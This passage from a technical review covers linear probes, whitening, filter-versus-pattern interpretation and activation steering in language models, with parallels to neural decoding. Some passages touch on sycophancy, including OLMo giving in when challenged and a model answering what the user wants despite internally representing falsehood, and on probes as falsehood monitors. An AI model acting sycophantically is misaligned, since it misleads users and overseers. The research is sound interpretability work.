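where vₖ is the weight on the k-th whitened direction, λₖ is that direction's original variance, and Σₖ means a sum over directions. The division by λₖ makes noisy directions cheap to use. Whitening the data first gives every direction the same price.

Holstege and colleagues first simulated 1,000 training examples with a genuine feature, a misleading one and many coordinates of pure noise. The misleading feature had five times the scale of the genuine one and agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples but only half of the test examples. Without whitening, the probe relied heavily on the misleading feature and used the noise coordinates to fit the exceptions. Whitening made the probe almost perfect as long as there were fewer noise coordinates than training examples.

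They also proved what the weights tend towards when there are many examples and even more noise coordinates. With the simulation's values, the misleading feature affects the whitened probe's output only about 2% as much as the genuine feature does.

They then used three standard tests, each with a known misleading cue:

- Waterbirds asks whether a photograph shows a waterbird or a landbird. The background matches the bird in about 95% of the 4,795 training images, and only 56 of them show waterbirds on land.
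- CelebA asks whether a person is blond, and most of the blond people in the training set are women.
- MultiNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "not" are more common in contradictions.

The probes read the final layer of networks already trained on each task. Holstege and colleagues measured accuracy in the worst group, for example waterbirds on land. On Waterbirds, whitening raised this accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over no preprocessing, and by 23.6 points over rescaling each coordinate separately. It also significantly improved accuracy on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. Results were broadly similar with newer networks. Adding whitening to three existing methods for resisting misleading cues improved two of them on Waterbirds and otherwise made little difference.

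Lee and colleagues likely found the opposite because they tested on examples from the same datasets as the training examples, where any cue that helped in training still helped. Holstege and colleagues instead scored the groups in which the cue was wrong.

The estimated covariance was also much less reliable in Lee and colleagues' experiment. On TruthfulQA, they had somewhat fewer training examples than coordinates and whitened without shrinkage. In Holstege and colleagues' simulations, whitening without shrinkage did worst when the numbers of examples and noise coordinates were about equal. Holstege and colleagues' main results use shrinkage that adjusts each noise mode separately, and the Waterbirds dataset has more than twice as many training images as coordinates.

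Holstege and colleagues did not test truth probes, and their results give little reason to expect that whitening would fix the reversal on negated statements. Whitening helps when the misleading cue lies in noisier directions than the genuine signal. Negation was the misleading cue in MultiNLI, the test where whitening produced no significant gain, and they suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature in that dataset.

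A different result does support keeping the low-variance directions. Bhandari and colleagues reduced Gemma's activations from 2,304 directions to the 64 with the most variance and retrained a small neural network on them. The network kept 85% of its above-chance AUROC on TriviaQA and 95% on HaluEval, but only 56% on PopQA, so a researcher who tested only the first two would have missed most of the loss. With 16 directions, the PopQA score was no longer distinguishable from chance.

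### Training on varied texts

When the training set is more varied, cues that differ between datasets partly cancel in the probe's estimate of δ and appear in its estimate of Σ as variation that the probe should give little weight. Cho and colleagues found that a probe trained on TruthfulQA alone had an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. Training on three datasets and testing on the one left out raised the AUROC in all five instruction-tuned models. In Mistral 7B, it rose by 0.42 on one dataset and 0.33 on another, and in the 3-billion-parameter Llama by 0.24 and 0.23.

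A larger study by Junteng Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used more than 40 datasets. According to Ying and colleagues' summary, probes trained on a single dataset lost about 25% in accuracy on new datasets, while those trained on the whole collection generalised robustly.

Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all their kinds of truth and lying, and it did about as well on each kind as the best separate probe. They conclude that a general truth direction exists even where probes fail to transfer between pairs of datasets. But a probe that works on all of its training datasets is weak evidence for a shared representation. If truth moves activations by (2, 0) in one dataset and (0, 2) in another, a probe with weights (1, 1) detects both, although the two signals have nothing in common. With thousands of coordinates and about ten datasets, such weights almost always exist. Success on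 a dataset left out of training, as in the study by Cho and colleagues, is stronger evidence.

The model can also change after someone has trained a probe. Ying and colleagues compared Llama models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. A probe trained on four ordinary kinds of truth detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the original 70-billion-parameter model, but a probe trained the same way on the chatbot reached only 0.62. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Because they retrained the probes for each version, the drops show that the signals for ordinary truth and for sycophancy became less alike. A probe carried over unchanged could do worse.

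### Changing states in the brain

A brain has to read the same neurons while attention, alertness and learning alter their correlations. Whether a fixed readout still works depends on which correlations change. The table illustrates this with the invented pair of neurons with δ = (4, 2) and variances of 2.5, giving squared d′ as their noise correlation falls from 0.8.

| Noise correlation | Weights fixed at (2, −1) | Weights fixed at (2, 1) | Weights refitted |
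|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.0 | 4.9 | 8.0 |
| 0.4 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 2.9 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The weights (2, −1) are ideal at a correlation of 0.8 and get steadily worse as the correlation falls, while the weights (2, 1), which ignore the correlation, get better. A fixed readout that ignores much of the correlation would therefore explain why the monkeys in Ni and colleagues' study performed better when attention or practice lowered noise correlations in V4. A readout that relied on cancelling strongly correlated noise would have done worse.

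The relationship between correlations and performance was also the same for attention as for practice, as we would expect if the neurons' activity changed while the readout stayed roughly the same. The evidence is indirect, because attention also changes the neurons' average responses, and the monkeys could have adjusted their readout. The general decoder hypothesis offers a reason why the brain might keep one set of weights, but Ni and colleagues did not track the weights from one state to another.

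Larger swings in alertness don't necessarily disturb a readout of direction. In the earlier example of a shared gain, with preferred directions spread evenly around a circle, the best weights are proportional to f′ᵢ/fᵢ, the slope of each tuning curve divided by its height. A rise in gain then changes the output in proportion to the sum of the slopes, which is close to zero, so the weights stay nearly ideal however much the gain fluctuates. A lasting rise in gain does enlarge the difference in output between two directions, but a threshold at zero, halfway between the two outputs, still separates them.

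Learning can also add noise that leaves the best weights alone, such as the information-limiting correlations that Liu, Pletenev and colleagues saw increase in macaques. If the covariance changes from Σ to Σ + εδδᵀ, the Sherman–Morrison identity gives

(Σ + εδδᵀ)⁻¹δ = Σ⁻¹δ / (1 + εδᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

The weights shrink but keep their direction, so the old readout is still the best one, although it is less accurate. Mistaken beliefs in a language model have the same form. If mistakes were the only difference on subjects the model knows less well, a truth probe would be less accurate there, but retraining it would not help.

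## Does a direction that reads truth well show what the model uses?

A direction that reads truth well does not show what the model uses, because even an accurate probe may read something that does not affect the model's answer. The probe's weights show how to read truth from the activations, but a coordinate with a large weight may carry no information about truth. To show that the model uses a direction, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

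### Filters and patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguished filters from patterns, which researchers often confuse. A filter is the set of weights that reads a variable best, and a pattern is how activity changes with the variable. For two classes with the same covariance Σ and means that differ by δ, the filter is Σ⁻¹δ and the pattern is δ.

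Suppose coordinate 1 contains a concept plus some noise, such as a heartbeat in a brain recording, and coordinate 2 contains only the same noise. Subtracting coordinate 2 from coordinate 1 recovers the concept exactly, so the best filter is (1, −1). But only coordinate 1 changes when the concept does, so the pattern is (1, 0). The filter's weights show only that at least one coordinate carries the concept, even though their equal size makes it look as if both carry it equally.

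A coordinate whose average doesn't change with the concept can even get the larger weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the class averages differ by 3 in the first channel and are equal in the second. The channels have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best weighting gives the second channel twice the weight of the first, and using the second channel raises squared d′ from 8.8 to 21.4.

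To convert a filter w into a pattern, we multiply it by the covariance:

pattern ∝ Σw.

Each entry of Σw is the covariance between one coordinate and the filter's output. For LDA, w is Σ⁻¹δ, so Σw is δ. Haufe and colleagues use the covariance of all the data, both classes combined. If the classes are the same size, this covariance is Σ + δδᵀ/4, and multiplying it by w gives (1 + d′²/4)δ, which has the same direction as δ. In the earlier example of truth and topic, multiplying the best weights, (5, −4), by Σ gives (9, 0), which points along the truth direction. For a probe whose weights aren't proportional to Σ⁻¹δ, Σw describes what that probe responds to and can differ from δ.

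Haufe and colleagues contrast a surgeon, who must know which tissue supports a function, with a device that lets a paralysed person communicate, which only has to read brain activity accurately. A monitor that flags false statements is like the device and can use a filter, but a researcher who wants to change how a model handles truth is more like the surgeon. Neuroimaging researchers still convert filters to patterns. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* does this because decoders give weight to sources with no relevant signal to cancel correlated noise. In image classifiers, *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) found that distractors pulled classifier weights away from the true concept direction, and that patterns matched it better.

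### Directions between the filter and the pattern

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, placed both directions in a single family. For a direction v of length 1, let V be the variance of the activations along v, and R² the squared correlation between the activations' component along v and the concept's label. Each member of the family maximises

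R² × V^γ

for some value of γ. When γ is 0, only prediction counts and the result is the filter. When γ is 1, the product is proportional to (vᵀδ)², which is largest when v points along δ, so the result is the pattern. As γ grows further, v turns towards the direction with the most variance, whatever the concept.

The directions between the filter and the pattern are familiar ones. Setting the derivative to zero for γ between 0 and 1 gives

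v ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, with λ = γV/(1 − γ).

These are the weights of the least-squares probe with an L2 penalty described earlier.

Fel and colleagues compared the directions on a version of the Waterbirds photographs in which the background always matched the bird, so the 2,066 training labels did not reward a classifier for relying on the bird instead of the background. They estimated a background direction from separate images that showed each bird on both backgrounds. During training, they penalised the classifier if its output changed along that direction. They then measured accuracy in the worst group, as in the earlier tests.

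With the filter as the penalised direction, worst-group accuracy was only 61% to 63%. It was about 80% with a logistic regression probe and about 90% with δ. Accuracy stayed near that level for γ between 1 and 2, then fell.

The geometry explains why the filter did badly. When the background changes, the activations move by δ on average, so the output of a classifier with weights c moves by cᵀδ on average. The classifier ignores the background only if cᵀδ = 0, and penalizing its weights along the filter doesn't guarantee that. In the truth and topic example, the weights (4, 5) are perpendicular to the filter (5, −4), but the output still rises by 8 when a false statement becomes true.

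Estimation error probably added to the gap. The directions in the family came from a validation set of 512 images with 384 coordinates each, which is too few images to estimate the inverse covariance accurately.

### Accurate probes that change nothing

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested whether Llama 2 7B uses the directions that probes find. They gave the model 8,000 names, each followed by "was born in 19", so that the next digit would give the decade. They fitted least-squares probes, with and without an L2 penalty, to predict the birth year from the activations at the end of the name.

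To test a direction, they took the model's activations for two people and replaced the first activation's component along that direction with the second's. If the model uses the direction to determine birth year, its answer for the first person should move towards the second person's decade. For comparison, they used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction specifically to make these swaps work.

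The table gives mean squared errors. The birth years are scaled to have a variance of 1, and the error after a swap is in squared decades.

| Direction | Error in reading birth year | Error after the swap | Variance along the direction | Angle to the swap-trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe without a penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 85° |
| Probe with a penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26° |
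| Trained on swaps | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The error is also 13.7 without any swap, so swapping along the direction that read birth year best had no effect. If the model read birth year with that probe's weights, the swap would have completely replaced one person's reading with the other's.

The reason lies in the probe's weight on each principal component, which is like a noise mode but calculated from all the variation in the activations. With n examples and a penalty of λ, the weight is

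covariance with birth year / (variance + λ/n).

A component unrelated to birth year still has some covariance with it by chance. If the component's variance is 0.01, its weight without a penalty is typically about 0.11. The penalty that worked best adds 1.25 to every variance, which cuts this weight to 0.0009. For a component with a variance of 4 and a correlation of 0.5 with birth year, the weight falls only from 0.25 to 0.19. Without a penalty, thousands of low-variance components that the model doesn't use can therefore dominate a probe.

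In Llama, testing on new people would have exposed the problem, because the error of the probe without a penalty rose to 0.38, compared with 0.28 for the other probe. But in a small transformer trained on sequences from an artificial random process, the probe without a penalty also had less than a tenth of the other probe's error on new data, yet moving the activations along its directions barely changed the output. So good predictions on new examples don't guarantee that a model uses a direction.

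Making the penalty too strong also made the swaps in Llama less effective. As the penalty grows, the probe's direction approaches the estimated pattern, so the pattern was not the best direction here, unlike on Waterbirds. Sampling error could explain the difference. Llama's largest component has a variance of 25,570, so chance alone gives it a covariance with birth year of about 1.8. The covariance between birth year and the penalised probe's direction can't exceed about 2. Noise in a single component can therefore make up much of the estimated pattern, and it can distort a difference of means in the same way.

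Even the penalised probe gave only partial control. The typical error was 2.7 decades after a swap and 3.7 without one. Emneby and colleagues also used the swap results to choose the penalty strength. They tested one large model and a continuous quantity, so logistic regression probes for truth may not behave the same way.

### Readable but unused

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, studied a task with a known formula. They trained small transformers to find the digit at position D of a number N written in base B, counting positions from the right, starting at 0. In base 16, for example, 255 has the digit 15 in positions 0 and 1. The answer is the remainder when N/B^D, rounded down, is divided by B. Three trained models averaged 99.83% accuracy on new combinations of number and base.

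Linear probes suggested that the models followed the formula step by step. At the token for D, a probe explained essentially all the variance in B^D and 96% of the variance in N/B^D. A linear prediction from N, B and D themselves explained only 25% and 50%, respectively.

Darade and Thorat then replaced what the model's answer positions read from that token with what the same token provided in another problem, leaving the rest of the computation alone. If the other problem differed only in N or only in B, the answer never changed. If it differed only in D, the model switched to the other problem's answer 99.84% of the time. The answer positions therefore took D from the token but not N/B^D, even though a probe could read N/B^D there.

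The probes could also read much of this information from untrained networks with random weights, so it was partly a by-product of the architecture and the inputs. The experiment doesn't rule out that the model calculates N/B^D somewhere else, such as at the answer positions.

A model can also stop relying on information that remains readable. Fel and colleagues trained classifiers for Waterbirds on top of a frozen image network. With penalties along δ, worst-group accuracy exceeded 94%, but the background was as readable as before because the activations hadn't changed. When they trained the whole network, the original background probe still had an AUROC near 1 under some penalties.

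They found a similar result with sycophancy in OLMo 3 7B. Ordinary training on pairs of better and worse replies made the model more likely to abandon its answer when a user challenged it. Adding a penalty along δ kept this tendency near its level before the training, but a newly fitted linear probe still perfectly separated replies that gave in from replies that didn't. Similarly, a truth probe could correctly classify a statement as false while the model's answer depends on what the user wants to hear.

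### When steering along a mean difference works

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations as it generates text. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) compared several directions for making LLaMA 7B more truthful on TruthfulQA. They shifted the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. For each direction, they used the strength that worked best.

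| Direction | Answers both true and informative |
|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| Probe weights | 34.8% |
| δ | 42.3% |

Steering along the pattern, δ, worked better than steering along the filter, as Haufe and colleagues' distinction would suggest. But steering along δ also changed the model's word predictions more overall, so part of its advantage may be that it can be applied more strongly.

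Li and colleagues also reported that their probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers, and took this as a sign that the model contains information its answers don't reflect. But the two figures aren't on the same scale, because random guessing would give a probe 50% accuracy, while the unsteered model answered truthfully only 31.6% of the time.

Steering works much better for some behaviours than for others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat by steering along δ. Steering moved about a third of the test answers in the wrong direction, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours. It was more reliable when the two classes had a larger d′ along δ and when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions.

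The d′ along δ was not significantly correlated with the d′ along the LDA direction, but the LDA values are hard to interpret. Braun calculated them on the same 1,000 activations used for fitting. Each activation has 4,096 coordinates, and with fewer examples than coordinates, LDA can separate even random labels. The lack of a significant correlation is therefore only weak evidence that we can learn little about steering from the best readout.

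In a larger comparison, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used six models and 38 datasets, five of them about truthfulness. Their signal-to-noise ratio is

S = |δ|² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋),

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariances of the two classes. S had a correlation of 0.76 with how strongly steering changed the model's preference between two answers. The correlation was 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer. Manifold capacity, the measure of separability described earlier, was a weaker predictor in every model.

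Unlike d′, S counts the variance in every direction, including directions perpendicular to δ. That variance matters because it makes δ harder to estimate. With T independent examples in each class, the cosine between the estimated and true δ is roughly

1 / √(1 + 1/(TS)).

If S is 0.01, 250 examples per class give a cosine of about 0.85, and 2,500 give 0.98. In simulations with a known feature direction, Bhattarai and Alhanai found a rank correlation of 0.91 between S and how closely the estimated δ matched that direction.

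More examples fix this kind of failure, but they don't help if a behaviour has no consistent direction. For most of Braun's behaviours, the vector from 150 pairs already had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from all 500, so a shortage of examples probably doesn't explain most of the failures. Both studies measured correlations across datasets, so neither shows that better separation causes better steering.

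### What interventions settle

The choice correlations that neuroscientists measure in animals are the entries of the pattern Σw after scaling. A neuron can have a high choice correlation without influencing the choice, and a coordinate can likewise correlate with a language model's answers without influencing them. Showing that the brain uses the neuron, or that the model uses the coordinate, requires an intervention.

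An exact intervention in a model shows whether a particular change at a particular place affects the output for the texts tested. But the intervention can create activations that never occur in ordinary use, so the model may not normally reach its answers that way.

This can happen even when researchers copy values from real inputs. Suppose coordinate 1 is 4 for true statements and 0 for false ones, but no later layer reads it. Coordinate 2 is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed. Swapping the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from a true statement into a false one adds (2, 2) to the activation. The output changes because coordinate 2 changed, although the model never uses that coordinate to represent truth. Emneby and colleagues cite a 2024 warning by Makelov and colleagues about this kind of error, and reduced the risk by copying components from real people.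 This keeps the component along the swapped direction within its normal range, but the activation as a whole may still fall outside its own.

Steering can move activations much further. Li and colleagues' best setting for δ shifted each selected head's output by 20 standard deviations along the direction. Stronger steering also made the model reply "I have no comment" more often. That reply counts as truthful, so a higher truthfulness score can partly reflect caution. For this reason, they also required answers to be informative.

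A lack of effect is also hard to interpret, because the same information may reach the output by several routes. When Darade and Thorat replaced what the answer positions read from the token for D at only one layer, 68% of answers switched. Replacing it at every layer switched nearly all of them. In a model with more redundancy, changing a single layer might have had no visible effect even though the model used the information.

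Successful steering doesn't identify a unique direction either. Braun trained vectors for each behaviour from seven prompt styles. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, yet on average the seven styles produced vectors that steered about equally well.
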